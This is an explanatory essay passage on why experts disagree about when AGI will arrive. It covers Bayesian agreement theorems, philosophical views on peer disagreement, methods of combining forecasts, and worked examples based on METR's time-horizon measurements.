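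To keep this habit, Ben has to believe that he would have been less likely to acquire it in a world where AGI was close. That seems false if he chose economics because his school had a good economics teacher. He could argue more plausibly that economists became sceptical by studying many technologies that took decades to change the economy, and would have been less sceptical if change had usually been fast. But Ana can argue that her field's habits come from watching AI systems improve. Ben must also believe that the differences between her prior and his have nothing to do with when AGI will arrive, which is hard to believe about someone who builds the systems. They are then arguing about which field's habits have been more reliable, and they can look for evidence on that.

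Aumann would describe the case differently, because he allowed "information" to include experience, upbringing and even genetic makeup. On that definition, Ana's and Ben's training gave them different information, so each should treat the other's number as evidence of what the other learned. Ben still can't keep his 10% merely because he is an economist. But with such a broad definition, no two people have ever had the same information, so it is hard to see what could show that the common prior assumption is false.

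Pre-rationality is the most doubtful part of Hanson's argument. An objector quoted in *Reunderstanding Robin Hanson's Prerationality* suspects that he would have had far less rational beliefs if he had been born in the Dark Ages, and he thinks that this other self would simply have been mistaken. But pre-rationality requires him to treat the circumstances of his birth as evidence, as *Confusions Concerning Pre-Rationality* explains. He would have to say that medieval beliefs would deserve his confidence if he had been given them. Hanson concedes that the objector is not pre-rational by Hanson's definition, but says that his main target was disagreement among people who are not crazy and who all believe this of each other. This makes the argument less useful for AI, where people on each side often suspect that profession or social circle has misled the other side.

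### Can the same evidence support two opinions?

Philosophers have a parallel debate about evidence. *Uniqueness* is the view that a body of evidence supports exactly one rational opinion on a question, and *permissivism* is the view that it can support several. If uniqueness is true, rational people with the same evidence can't disagree, and the common prior assumption follows for them.

Roger White defended uniqueness in *Epistemic Permissiveness* (2005) by arguing that permitted opinions would be arbitrary. He considered a juror whose evidence would let her rationally believe either that the defendant is guilty or that he is innocent. White argued that studying the evidence would give her no better chance of being right than taking a pill that gave her one of the two beliefs at random. That seems absurd, so he concluded that the evidence can't permit both. Similarly, if 50% and 10% were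 both rational probabilities for AGI by 2035, Ana would struggle to explain why she shouldn't choose between them by tossing a coin.

Thomas Kelly replied that people can reasonably care to different degrees about believing truths and avoiding errors, an idea he took from William James. Someone anxious to avoid errors will need more evidence before believing anything. This argument works well for a juror, who can suspend judgment, but less well for forecasters, because giving AGI a 10% chance means giving its absence a 90% chance. Ben therefore isn't obviously being more cautious than Ana. Kelly also pointed out that uniqueness is least plausible when opinions are very precise. It would be strange if some body of evidence made 51% rational and 50% irrational. But a permissivist who accepts a gap of one percentage point may still reject a gap of 40.

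Miriam Schoenfield's reply, in *Permission to Believe* (2014), is more useful to forecasters. She thinks rational people can have different *epistemic standards*, or ways of getting from evidence to opinion. Each person regards her own standards as a good guide to the truth. So the juror has a reason to avoid the pill, because it might give her a belief that is probably false by her standards. Schoenfield also thinks the juror can admit that a different education would have given her different, equally rational standards, without taking this as a sign that she has made a mistake.

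Hanson would ask what reason the juror has to think her education gave her the more reliable standards. If she can answer only by applying those same standards, her answer is circular. Permissivists can reply that everyone has to assess evidence by some standards, even when assessing their own. The main question is whether people may rely on their standards while questioning where those standards came from. Such reliance is easier to accept when the two people's odds are similar than when one person's odds are nine times the other's.

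### Building a prior for AGI

Even if uniqueness is true, we still have to find the one correct prior. The economist John Harsanyi, whom Hédoin discusses, thought rationality could determine it, and suggested criteria such as simplicity and the principle of indifference. That principle gives possibilities equal probability when we have no reason to favour any of them. To apply it to AGI, however, we need to decide what the equal possibilities are. They could be years, amounts of research or increases in computing power.

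Tom Davidson addressed this problem in *Semi-Informative Priors over AI Timelines* (2021), a report for the funder Open Philanthropy. He asked what probability to give AGI before looking in detail at current AI systems. His framework treats the effort to build AGI as a series of *trials*, each of which might succeed. A forecaster estimates the chance of success on the first trial from a *reference class*, a group of past cases that resemble AGI. Each failed trial is evidence that the problem is harder than it seemed, so it lowers the estimated chance of success on the next.

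If every trial has the same unknown chance of success, a standard rule gives

chance of success within the next k trials = k ÷ (m + n + k − 1)

Here n is the number of trials that have already failed, and the first trial had a 1 in m chance of success. Suppose serious work began in 1956, the year of the workshop that gave the field its name, and we want the chance of AGI within ten years of 2026. If a trial is a calendar year, 70 have failed and the next ten years contain ten more. We could instead define a trial as the amount of research done in an average year since 1956. Then 70 have still failed, but if researchers do as much work in the next ten years as in the last 70, those ten years contain 70 more trials.

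The first-trial chance depends on the reference class. Someone who compares AGI with ambitious research projects might choose 1 in 50, while someone who compares it with the few inventions that transformed the whole economy might choose 1 in 1,000. These inputs and the results in the table are illustrations, not Davidson's estimates.

| What counts as a trial | First-trial chance of 1 in 50 | First-trial chance of 1 in 1,000 |
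|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 7.8% | 0.9% |
| An average past year's research | 37% | 6.1% |

The highest answer is about 40 times the lowest, although all four use the same rule and the same history. None of the choices is obviously irrational. Research effort seems a better measure of progress than calendar time, but ideas may become harder to find, in which case a unit of research produces less progress now than in 1960. A forecaster can average over several choices, as Davidson did, but then has to choose the weights.

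This early framework leaves out, by design, most of what people have learned since. It counts a year in which AI systems learn to write software as one more failure, just like a year in which they learn nothing. Faster growth in research or computing power adds trials, but a forecaster has to multiply the odds by a likelihood ratio to use evidence about what the systems can do. With a ratio of ten, the table's 7.8% becomes about 46%, and its 0.9% about 9%. Davidson later built a model that starts from how much computing power AGI would need.

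Other forecasters have also moved away from semi-informative priors. *AI Timelines*, published by Habryka, is a written conversation from 2023 between Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy, Daniel Kokotajlo, then at OpenAI, and Ege Erdil of the research institute Epoch. In it, Kokotajlo said that he still gave these priors a little weight but preferred models based on computing power.

### Distrusting extraordinary conclusions

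Erdil gave those models a lot of weight too, but he described a "general skepticism of arguments that imply wild conclusions". The three discussed when humanity or its descendants would use a thousand times as much energy as in 2023. Erdil said he could imagine a compelling story in which this happened within 10 or 20 years and an equally compelling one in which it didn't, and that he found it difficult to judge how far to trust either. Kokotajlo replied that the wildness of a conclusion was "a pretty poor guide to truth" compared with building models and debating them with people who disagree.

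Erdil defended himself by comparing his approach to that of a sensible gambler, who bets less than her own estimates recommend because other bettors may know something she doesn't. Similarly, he limits how much any single argument can change his mind. He applied this limit less strictly to the question of when AI could replace people in 99% of fully remote jobs. He gave a 50% chance that in 30 years he would think Davidson's later model had captured most of what mattered, which he considered high for such an uncertain subject. He said that if he accepted that kind of model completely, he would more or less agree with Cotra.

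Suppose a model gives a 60% chance of AGI by a certain date, and you would put the chance at 10% if the model were wrong. Your overall probability is 35% if you trust the model at 50%, and 55% if you trust it at 90%. Two people who agree about everything inside the model can therefore still differ by 20 percentage points.

The 10% in this example also needs a basis. Erdil said that without the model he would fall back on the longer timescales that suit a technology which seems possible but which nobody has a concrete plan to build. When one of the others pressed him on why AGI should take 30 years after 2030, rather than three or 300, he said he was giving the betting odds he would accept on intuition.

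Cotra thought that evidence could settle more of the disagreement. In her view, someone might have started out thinking it equally likely that AI would improve as computing power grew or remain unimpressive until somebody had a deep new insight, but events since then should have moved that person strongly towards the first possibility. If she is right, some of the dispute is about likelihood ratios, or how strongly the evidence favours one possibility over the other. Erdil's discount on arguments for extraordinary conclusions makes that dispute harder to settle, because it applies to Cotra's argument too.

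They could test the discount by counting how often past arguments for extraordinary technological change turned out to be right. But they would first have to agree on which arguments were similar enough to count. Someone who included every failed prediction of flying cars and limitless energy would get a very different answer from someone who included only forecasts that extended a long, steady trend.

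## Should an expert move towards an equally qualified opponent?

In Aumann's model, Ana takes account of Ben's probability because it may reflect evidence she hasn't seen. Once they have shared all their evidence, as Cotra, Kokotajlo and Erdil tried to do, that reason disappears. But Ana may still have misjudged the evidence, and Ben's disagreement is a sign that she did. Philosophers call this the problem of *peer disagreement*, where a peer is someone as well informed and as reliable on a question as oneself.

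### Splitting the bill

The best-known example is in Christensen's *Epistemology of Disagreement* (2007). Five friends agree to split a restaurant bill evenly and add a 20% tip. Christensen works out in his head that each of them owes $43, and a friend gets $45. The two have often done this before. They usually agree, and when they don't, each is right about half the time. Neither is tired or has drunk more wine than the other. Christensen thinks he should now consider $43 and $45 about equally likely. He also imagines two weather forecasters with the same data and equally good records, one of whom gives rain a 55% chance and the other 45%. Their work takes judgment as well as arithmetic, and he thinks they too should move towards each other.

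This is the *equal-weight view*, and *Reflection and Disagreement* (Elga, 2007) gives the main argument for it. Suppose Ana and Ben watch a series of close horse races, and she starts out thinking that he is as good a judge as she is. Whenever they disagree about the winner, she stays 70% confident that she is right. After 100 disagreements, she would expect to have been right about 70 times and would conclude that she was the better judge. But she hasn't learned who won any of the races. She has only compared Ben's answers with her own, which can't show that hers are better. Elga concludes that she should have been 50% confident each time.

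Equal weight doesn't always mean meeting halfway. In Elga's precise version, Ana asks what chance she would have given herself, before working on the problem, of being right if she and Ben disagreed in these circumstances. If the day turns out very hot, and she knows that Ben can't think in the heat, the answer might be 80%. By the same test, Christensen could have kept his $43 if his friend had said that each person owed $450, which is more than the whole bill. Even before doing the sum, he would have expected an answer that struck him as absurd to be wrong.

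### Does it matter who was right?

Defenders of the *steadfast view* think that Ana may sometimes keep her opinion, or most of it, even when a peer disagrees. Kelly (2011), in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, describes two peers who assign probabilities of 80% and 20% to a hypothesis on the same evidence, when the evidence supports 20%. On the equal-weight view, both should move to 50%. Kelly finds it implausible that they should move equally far when only one of them made a mistake. He also considers two people who assign 70% and 90% when the evidence supports only 30%. Splitting the difference would put both at 80%, and he doubts that comparing notes alone could make that opinion reasonable.

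Kelly still thinks people should take their peers' opinions into account. He imagines a mathematician who has a valid proof and shows it to one colleague after another, each of whom independently declares it unsound. She should become less certain, even though she is right. On his *total-evidence view*, what she should believe depends on both the original evidence and what her peers concluded from it. In the 80% and 20% case, the two opinions roughly balance while the original evidence still favours the lower figure, so the reasonable answer is between 20% and 50%. The more peers there are, the more their opinions count, provided they haven't copied each other.

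In *Disagreement, Question-Begging and Epistemic Self-Criticism*, Christensen accepts this answer for an outsider who sees the evidence and both opinions. He thinks it is wrong for the person who gave 20%, because she can't use her own opinion to check her own reasoning. He compares her to someone in a drug trial who has a 50% chance of having taken a pill that ruins people's ability to do algebra without their noticing. That person should trust her algebra less, but nobody else needs to trust theirs less. So the person at 20% may have to move all the way to 50%. The person at 80% may also end up at 50%, but he isn't fully rational, because he should have been at 20% to begin with.

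Both philosophers can therefore say that the person who made the mistake has more to correct. This is little help to Ana and Ben, who don't know which of them made it. Kelly replies that people who reason well have at least some ability to recognize that they have done so. This is plausible for someone who has just proved a theorem, but less so for someone who has just estimated the chance of AGI by 2035.

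### Judging an opponent fairly

Christensen thinks the two camps differ mainly over a principle called *Independence*. Under this principle, when Ana decides how seriously to take Ben's opinion about AGI, she should set aside the reasoning behind her own. She can't argue that AGI is likely by 2035, that Ben thinks otherwise, and that he must therefore be a poor judge of AI. Anyone could use that argument to dismiss any number of experts.

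The philosophers Jennifer Lackey and Ernest Sosa object that we sometimes have to judge people in this way. Suppose Ana works out the bill several times with pencil and calculator and always gets $43. Ben seems to have been just as careful, but he gets $45. Most people feel that Ana can stay confident, and her only reason for doubting Ben seems to be her own sum. Christensen replies that she has another reason, which she could have given before seeing the bill. When two people check so thoroughly and still announce different answers, one of them is probably joking, drunk or ill, and Ana can rule that out more easily for herself than for Ben. But this reply only works if the method almost never fails. With mental arithmetic, the most likely explanation is an ordinary slip that she wouldn't have noticed. AI forecasts are more like mental arithmetic, so an expert can rarely explain another expert's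 different date by assuming that something is wrong with him.

Kelly raises a second objection. If a stranger disagrees with you about dozens of unrelated things, you would naturally conclude that he is unreliable. Christensen accepts this and explains it with almanacs. Suppose 99% of almanacs are right 98% of the time, and the other 1% are nearly always wrong. Ana is sure that hers is one of the good ones. If a stranger's almanac contradicts it on one fact, her confidence in that entry should fall sharply, to about 60% by our calculation from these figures. If the two almanacs disagree on 17 facts in a row, the stranger almost certainly has one of the bad ones, and she can trust hers again.

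The facts in the almanacs are independent of each other, but opinions about AI often aren't. If Ben thinks that every technology runs into bottlenecks, he may disagree with Ana about arrival dates, takeoff speed and half a dozen benchmarks for that one reason. She should not count these disagreements as eight separate signs that he is a bad judge.

*Independence and New Ways to Remain Steadfast in the Face of Disagreement* (2016) presents further counterexamples and proposes a revised principle. Weatherson (2013) points out in *Disagreements, Philosophical and Otherwise* that some well-qualified philosophers reject the equal-weight view, so its supporters seem obliged by their own view to become less confident in it. Feldman (2009) concluded that the only true general principle about disagreement is that people should follow their evidence, though he thought that evidence about one's own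 possible errors could matter a great deal.

### Are AI forecasters peers?

The friends in the restaurant know they are equally reliable because they have checked past bills with a calculator. AI experts can't compare themselves this way, because nobody has a track record on AGI. They also differ in their knowledge and kinds of skill, and each side can suspect the other of bias.

So Ana usually can't establish that Ben is her peer. Whether she should still move depends on who has to prove what. Christensen considers two rules:

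- Ana must move towards Ben unless she has independent reason to think that she is the better judge.
- Ana must move towards Ben only to the extent that she has good independent reason to think that he is as good a judge as she is.

He prefers the second. Under the first, if a man in a tinfoil hat rejected nearly everything Ana believed, she would have to doubt nearly all of it, because she would have no undisputed beliefs left to show that she was the better judge. The first rule would also require almost all AI forecasters to change their views a lot, while the second would require less change because their evidence about each other's reliability is weak.

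But Ana's evidence about her own reliability on AGI is just as weak, so she can't use the lack of a track record to discount Ben's 10% while keeping her own 50%.

Elga's rule also applies when Ben is a better or worse judge than Ana. Suppose Ana thinks that, when they disagree, there is a 60% chance that her assessment is the one to adopt and a 40% chance that his is. She should then lower her probability of AGI by 2035 from 50% to 34% (0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 10%), even though she trusts her own judgment more than his.

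### When one disagreement leads to another

If people gave equal weight to everyone who was intelligent and well informed, they would have to suspend judgment about most of politics and philosophy. Elga thinks they can avoid this, and gives the example of two friends, Ann and Beth, who disagree about abortion. They have also discussed whether people have souls, whether doctors may withhold treatment from some dying infants, and how much rights matter in ethics. Ann thinks Beth is wrong about most of these questions. Even if Ann sets aside her reasoning about abortion itself, she expects Beth to be wrong about it, so she doesn't consider Beth a peer on that question.

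Elga argues that if Ann also set aside her views on all these related questions, she would lose so much of her moral outlook that she would no longer have a definite opinion of Beth's judgment. She may know that Beth is good at mathematics, but whether that makes someone good at ethics is partly an ethical question.

Christensen isn't sure about this, because Ann still knows that Beth is intelligent, honest and familiar with the arguments, which gives her some reason to respect Beth's opinion. He also observes that the pressure to compromise seems to weaken gradually as a dispute widens. His second rule explains this better than Elga's idea that at some point Ann has no definite opinion of Beth. The more Ann has to set aside, the less evidence she has about Beth's reliability, and the weaker her reason to move towards Beth's view.

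The three disputes about AI are connected in a similar way, though more loosely. Someone who thinks current methods are enough for human-level agents will tend to expect AGI soon. If they also think those agents could do AI research, they will probably expect fast growth afterwards. Erdil's distrust of arguments for wild conclusions would make him doubt both early dates and fast growth. But an opinion on one question doesn't determine the others. Someone who thinks AGI needs a new algorithm may expect it late and still expect a very fast takeoff, because plenty of computing hardware would already exist by the time the algorithm was found. Others may expect AGI soon but slow growth afterwards, because experiments would still take time.

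AI forecasters can also settle more questions without taking sides than Ann and Beth can. They can check how much computing power a company used or whether a system passed a test, and they largely agree that good forecasters are those whose predictions come true. But they disagree about which skills carry over to AGI. Someone who thinks AGI will come from extending existing trends in computing will trust the people who know those trends best, while someone who thinks it will develop like earlier technologies will trust people who have studied how long those took. Choosing whom to trust therefore involves taking a position on AI, much as Ann's view of Beth involves ethics.

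So Elga's argument partly excuses AI experts who don't move towards their opponents. Ana has some reason to discount Ben's forecast if she thinks he is wrong about algorithms and hardware, but they agree on enough that she should still give it some weight. Elga says his view requires much more deference than most people show. It could still leave two groups far apart for years, because people tend to regard those who share their general outlook as peers. Each group could then give its own members equal weight and learn little from the other.

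### How modest should a forecaster be?

In 2017, Gregory Lewis and Eliezer Yudkowsky took opposite sides on how far to defer to others. Lewis, a doctor, argued for deference in his essay *In Defence of Epistemic Modesty*. Yudkowsky, a writer known for warning about the dangers of AI, attacked what he called "modest epistemology" in his book *Inadequate Equilibria*.

Lewis distinguishes how a question looks to you from what you should believe after taking everyone's opinion into account. Ana can say that the arguments seem to her to support 50%. But when she makes a decision, she should use a figure that gives her own impression no more weight than any equally good judge's, and less than a better judge's. If she objects that she has studied the arguments carefully, Lewis's best reply is that the other experts have too. Their opinions already reflect those arguments, so if she moves back towards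 her own view because the arguments seem strong to her, she counts them twice.

Yudkowsky thinks that outsiders can sometimes see that the experts are wrong. His main example is the Bank of Japan. Persuaded by economists who wrote blogs, he believed that the bank was creating too little money and doing great harm to the economy. When the bank changed its policy and growth improved, he felt vindicated. He attributes the bank's mistake to its incentives. Ordinary people rarely beat the stock market because investors can profit by buying underpriced shares, but central bankers had little to gain personally from a better policy. Defenders of modesty often object that a crank would be just as confident. Yudkowsky replies that a good reasoner needn't give up a sound argument just because bad reasoners are confident too.

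The Bank of Japan case is weaker evidence against modesty than it seems. Yudkowsky was siding with some economists against others, and one success picked after the fact doesn't show how often such judgments succeed. But he is right that whether to defer depends on how the experts came to their opinions. Even a modest person has to judge this to decide whom to defer to.

AI forecasting has no consensus to defer to, so if Ana follows Lewis, she can't adopt "the experts' date". She can instead spread her probability across a wide range of dates and become less sure of her favourite. She can also publish both her own estimate and the one adjusted for other experts' views. If she published only the adjusted estimate, other people would find it harder to learn her own view and might count the same opinion several times.

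### Compromise without averaging

Suppose Ana and Ben both start at 50% for some claim. Each then sees different, independent evidence, and each arrives at 70%. Any average of their opinions is 70%, but this ignores the fact that there are two sets of evidence. Odds of 7 to 3 from a starting point of 1 to 1 mean that each person's evidence has a likelihood ratio of 7/3. Together the two sets give odds of 49 to 9, which is a probability of about 84%. The general rule is

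combined odds = Ana's odds × Ben's odds ÷ prior odds

Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues (2016), in *Updating on the Credences of Others*, use *synergy* for cases in which the combined probability is higher than anyone's original one. They argue that synergy is an advantage, though they admit it may look like a defect, and they fault other rules that can't produce it. *Updating on the evidence of others* (2024) explains that, for opinions about objective chances, multiplying in this way effectively adds the other person's evidence to your own.

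If Ana and Ben had reached 70% from the same evidence, multiplying would count that evidence twice. Their agreement could still make them slightly more confident, because it suggests that neither made a mistake. In Christensen's example, two peers are at 92% and 91%. If the one at 92% had lowered her figure a little to allow for possible errors, she should now go above 92%, although splitting the difference would take her down to 91.5%.

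The choice of method can matter even more when people disagree. The table shows some ways an outsider could combine 20% and 50%. The *geometric mean* of two odds is the square root of their product.

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Linear average of the probabilities | 35% |
| Geometric mean of the odds | 33% |
| Adding independent evidence, from a shared prior of 50% | 20% |
| Adding independent evidence, from a shared prior of 20% | 50% |
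| Adding independent evidence, from a shared prior of 10% | 69% |

The last three results differ because the same opinion can reflect very different evidence. Someone who started at 50% and is still there has learned nothing that favours either side, while someone who rose to 50% from 10% has learned a lot. An outsider should add up the evidence in this way only if the experts started from roughly the same prior and have mostly separate evidence. AI experts rely largely on the same published results, so they fail the second condition, and they may well fail the first. Averaging their opinions is therefore usually safer than adding up their evidence.

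The linear average suits an outsider who thinks one of the experts has the right model of AI progress but can't tell which. If each is equally likely to be right, the chance of AGI is halfway between 20% and 50%. The geometric mean makes more sense if both experts are reading the same evidence imperfectly, and each is as likely to overstate its strength as to understate it. It also has the advantage of giving the same result whether the outsider combines the opinions before or after updating on new evidence. If new evidence multiplies everyone's odds by four, the geometric mean gives 67% either way. The linear average gives 68% if she combines first and 65% if she updates first, unless she also gives more weight to the expert who had thought the new evidence more likely.

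For estimates of 20% and 50%, the linear average and the geometric mean of the odds give such similar results that the choice hardly matters. It matters much more when one expert is nearly certain. For 1% and 50%, the linear average is about 26%, while the geometric mean of the odds corresponds to a probability of about 9%. An outsider who suspects that the expert at 1% is overconfident should prefer the linear average, because one extreme opinion can shift the geometric mean a long way.

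Whichever method she chooses, she should combine probabilities rather than dates. If Ana is fairly sure AGI will arrive around 2030 and Ben is fairly sure it will arrive around 2060, the average of their dates is 2045, which both consider unlikely. Averaging the probabilities they give to each year keeps one peak around 2030 and another around 2060.

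## Why has shared evidence not settled when advanced AI will arrive?

Instead of averaging the experts' forecasts, an outsider might hope that their disagreement will disappear. AI companies keep releasing new models, everyone sees the results, and she might expect enough shared evidence to bring any two reasonable people to agree. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 that it does under certain conditions. As QuantEcon's online lecture *Merging of Opinions* explains, their theorem covers two people with different priors and the same information, whereas Aumann's covers two people with the same prior and different information.

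### What the theorem promises

Suppose Ana and Ben watch the same endless stream of observations and update by Bayes' rule. If Ben gives some probability to everything Ana considers possible, Ana should be certain that the difference between their predictions about the rest of the stream will shrink toward zero. If Ana also gives some probability to everything Ben considers possible, he should be certain of it too.

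QuantEcon illustrates merging with a simulated coin that lands heads 65% of the time, though strictly a related theorem covers a coin with a fixed bias. One person first gives heads an 11% chance on the next toss, and the other gives it 89%. After 600 tosses, their estimates are about 63.5% and 64.7%. But the probabilities they give to some claims about the future still differ by 23 percentage points. One such claim is that heads will make up more than about 64% of tosses in the long run.

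AI experts see only a few important results a year, so they don't have the equivalent of 600 tosses, and the theorem puts no general limit on how long opinions take to merge. They would also like to agree before AGI arrives, while agreement is still useful.

The condition about ruling things out is harder to meet than it sounds. If the 3.9% of researchers who called AGI impossible in the Cybernews poll meant a probability of exactly zero, no evidence could change their minds, because zero multiplied by any likelihood ratio is still zero. Most of them probably meant "very unlikely". But people can also rule things out without being dogmatic. Suppose Ana gives a 30% chance that a coin is exactly fair and spreads the other 70% smoothly over every possible bias. Ben spreads all of his probability smoothly, so he gives zero probability to any single value, including exactly fair. Both consider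 every finite run of tosses possible. But if the coin is fair, Ana will become almost certain of it after enough tosses, while Ben's probability will stay at zero however many he sees.

Nielsen and Stewart prove in *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting* that, in such cases, two people's opinions will either merge or end up completely opposed about something. Ana should give a 70% chance to the first outcome and 30% to the second. Nielsen and Stewart also argue that no principle of rationality requires two people to rule out the same things, so the theorem can't show that people whose opinions fail to merge are irrational.

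This matters less for arrival dates than it might seem. Ana and Ben would still agree about the next toss of the fair coin. They disagree about a claim that no finite number of tosses can settle. "Current methods will never produce AGI" is a similar claim, but if Ana and Ben have agreed on a definition of AGI, they will know by 2036 whether "AGI by 2035" was true. Their disagreement before then, when they have seen only limited evidence, still needs explaining.

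### Five results in favour of scaling

Suppose Ana gives the scaling view a probability of 80%, and Ben gives it 10%. Over the next few years they see five results, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.5 in favour of the scaling view. Together the five have a ratio of 1.5⁵, or about 7.6. Ana's odds rise from 4:1 to about 30:1, which is a probability of 97%, and Ben's rise from 1:9 to about 0.84:1, which is 46%.

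Ana's odds are still 36 times Ben's, as they were at the start, but the evidence has moved Ben from dismissing the scaling view to thinking it about as likely as not. After 13 such results, their probabilities would differ by less than five percentage points.

All this depends on Ben accepting the figure of 1.5. The table shows what happens if he doesn't.

| Results seen | Ana | Ben, with a ratio of 1.5 | Ben, with a ratio of 1 | Ben, with a ratio of 0.8 |
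|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Five | 97% | 46% | 10% | 3.5% |
| Ten | 99.6% | 86% | 10% | 1.2% |

If Ben's ratio is one, his odds never change, and after five results Ana's odds are about 270 times his. If his ratio is 0.8, he thinks the results count slightly against the scaling view. He might say that if scaling were enough, AI would by now have improved at every kind of work, but the news keeps being about programming. Their odds then move further apart with every result they share.

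Nielsen and Stewart prove that evidence pushes two people in opposite directions exactly when one thinks the evidence is more likely if a hypothesis is true and the other thinks it is more likely if the hypothesis is false. This can happen even to people who start out agreeing. In one of their examples, Ana gives a claim a 90% chance of being true, Ben gives it 10%, and an unrelated fair coin is about to be tossed. Both give a 50% chance to the hypothesis that either the claim is true and the coin lands heads, or the claim is false and the coin lands tails. When the coin lands heads, Ana's probability for this hypothesis rises to 90% and Ben's falls to 10%. A test result can likewise push apart two people who agreed about when AGI will arrive but disagreed about what the test measures.

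Ana and Ben may also disagree about how many of the results count as separate evidence. Multiplying the five ratios is correct only if each result would still be news to someone who knew about the others. If all five are improvements at programming that come from the same training method, together they may be little more evidence than one result. A single ratio of 1.5 takes Ana to 86% and Ben to 14%. So an expert who complains that the other side keeps citing the same evidence under different names could accept every result and still hardly change their estimate.

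### Doubting the test

A small, reasonable doubt can have the same effect as Ben's rejection of the 1.5, which we could call stubborn. *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning* (Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz, 2016) considers two people who are almost sure what their evidence means. In a version of its main example adapted to AI, Ana starts by giving the scaling view a probability of 2/3, Ben gives it 1/3, and both follow an endless series of tests. Ana expects AI to pass very close to 80% of the tests if the scaling view is true and 20% if it is false. Ben's figures are 85% and 15%. Each also thinks there is a tiny chance that the tests are irrelevant to the question, in which case AI could pass any share of them.

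If AI passes 80% of the tests, Ana becomes almost certain that the scaling view is true. Ben expected 85% or 15%, and after thousands of tests he can't attribute the difference to luck. He concludes that the tests don't measure what he thought, and returns to his original probability of 1/3. If AI passes 85%, he becomes almost certain of the scaling view and she returns to 2/3. Before the tests begin, each is almost sure that they will learn the truth and that the other won't.

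Blackwell and Dubins's theorem still holds here. After enough tests, Ana and Ben agree on how many future tests AI will pass, but they still disagree about what passing shows. The theorem guarantees agreement on that question only if the observations would eventually settle it.

How far this applies to real experts depends on the kind of doubt they have. Acemoglu and colleagues show that disagreement can last if the probability of a surprising pass rate falls slowly as the rate moves away from the expected one. If it falls very fast, as under a normal distribution, a small doubt causes only a small disagreement. They also show that two people's opinions can stay close for a long time before diverging. Suen (2025), in *Biased Information and Opinion Polarisation*, derives persistent disagreement from a related assumption, that people disagree about how biased public information is. Much of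 what the public knows about new AI systems comes from the companies selling them, so experts could easily disagree about how biased that information is.

Acemoglu and colleagues compare this to a search for a secret nuclear weapons programme. Radioactive residue at three sites would look like proof, but if the inspectors found it everywhere in the country, they would start to suspect their instruments. Many AI sceptics have similarly come to doubt the tests as AI systems passed one supposedly difficult test after another. This is reasonable, provided they can say in advance which test would convince them. Someone who decides that a test was uninformative only after AI has passed it will never learn anything from tests.

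### What METR measures

The best-known evidence on arrival dates comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR records how long skilled people take to complete tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It then works out a model's *time horizon*, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. A model with a 12-hour horizon has about an even chance of completing a task that would take a skilled person 12 hours, though the model itself may need much less time.

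METR put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, at about 12 hours. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, found that horizons had doubled every 89 days since 2024 and every 196 days since 2019. Wiblin's *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026) uses a recent doubling time of four months. The exact horizons of the best models are now unknown because, as Wiblin also points out, they have reached the top of METR's scale, and METR hasn't been able to devise standard tasks long enough to challenge them.

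Wiblin gives four reasons why the graph is less impressive than it looks:

- The tasks are mostly clean and well specified. Programming suits AI unusually well because a computer can check automatically whether the code works, which lets companies train models on huge numbers of attempts.
- Programming is only part of AI research, and a shrinking part of what people at AI companies do as AI takes it over. The messier parts could lag many years behind.
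- The people METR times have never seen the code before. Someone who worked with it every day might finish some of the tasks in a tenth of the time.
- Employers need much more than 50% reliability before they can do without people. By METR's rule of thumb, when a model succeeds half the time on tasks of some length, there are about a third that it always completes, a third that it sometimes completes and a third that it never does.

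### From a horizon to a date

If horizons keep doubling at a steady rate, anyone can turn METR's graph into a forecast:

time to wait = doubling time × log₂(required horizon ÷ current horizon)

The logarithm is the number of times the current horizon has to double. The forecaster has to choose the required horizon. It could be 2,000 hours, roughly a year's work for one person, which is 7.4 doublings from 12 hours, or 200,000 hours, roughly a year's work for a team of a hundred, which is 14 doublings. The table gives the waiting times from February 2026.

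| Doubling time | 2,000 hours | 200,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 1.8 years (2027) | 3.4 years (2029) |
| 4 months | 2.5 years (2028) | 4.7 years (2030) |
| 196 days | 4.0 years (2030) | 7.5 years (2033) |

The required horizons differ by a factor of 100 and the doubling times by a factor of more than two, but the dates are less than six years apart. Hastings-Woodhouse's *Why there's so much disagreement about the timeline for advanced AI* found a similarly modest spread in 2025. AI would complete month-long tasks by the end of the decade if the doubling time was seven months, and in 2027 if it was four months.

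Two of Wiblin's objections would delay these dates by only a few years. If people who know the code would take a tenth of the time, we should divide the current horizon by ten, which adds 3.3 doublings. If AI is reliable only on tasks, say, an eighth as long as its 50% horizon, that adds another three. Together they add about a year and a half at the fastest doubling time and less than three and a half years at the slowest. The latest date in the table moves from 2033 to about 2037.

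Adjustments like these aren't enough to move an expert's forecast to 2050, the LEAP panel's headline date. Even with the 200,000-hour requirement, a 2050 arrival would mean that horizons double only about every 21 months from now on, less than a third of the rate of METR's long-run average. So someone who expects AGI around 2050 must think either that the trend will slow sharply or that time horizons are the wrong measure.

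There are respectable arguments that progress will slow and that it will speed up. Hastings-Woodhouse reports the common view that companies can't keep increasing their spending at the present rate much beyond 2030, because the largest computing clusters would by then cost around a trillion dollars. If AGI hasn't arrived by then, its chance of arriving in any given year might start to fall. But AI that speeds up AI research could shorten the doubling time.

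The argument that METR measures the wrong thing rests on the tasks that models never complete. If those tasks are just harder versions of the others, models will complete them after the time horizon doubles a few more times. But if they need something that doesn't improve with programming ability, such as handling conflicting instructions or learning an employer's habits over months, the horizon could reach 200,000 hours while AI still couldn't do most office jobs. We can't tell which is true from METR's graph, because METR chose tasks that it could specify clearly and score.

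Ana and Ben could therefore agree on every point on the graph and still predict arrival dates for AGI that are decades apart. Acemoglu and colleagues model this situation, in which two people expect the same results from the next tests but interpret them differently.

### How decisive was the evidence of 2026?

80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* describes how forecasts of AGI's arrival moved earlier after OpenAI introduced its first reasoning models in late 2024, moved later in the second half of 2025, and were moving earlier again by early 2026. AI researcher Andrej Karpathy called AI agents "slop" in October 2025 and thought they would take another decade to work. Two months later he wrote that he had never felt so far behind as a programmer. But according to Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from about 40 benchmarks,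 kept rising at much the same rate from September 2024 onwards. Since forecasts swung while the index rose steadily, at least some people were probably giving too much weight to the latest news.

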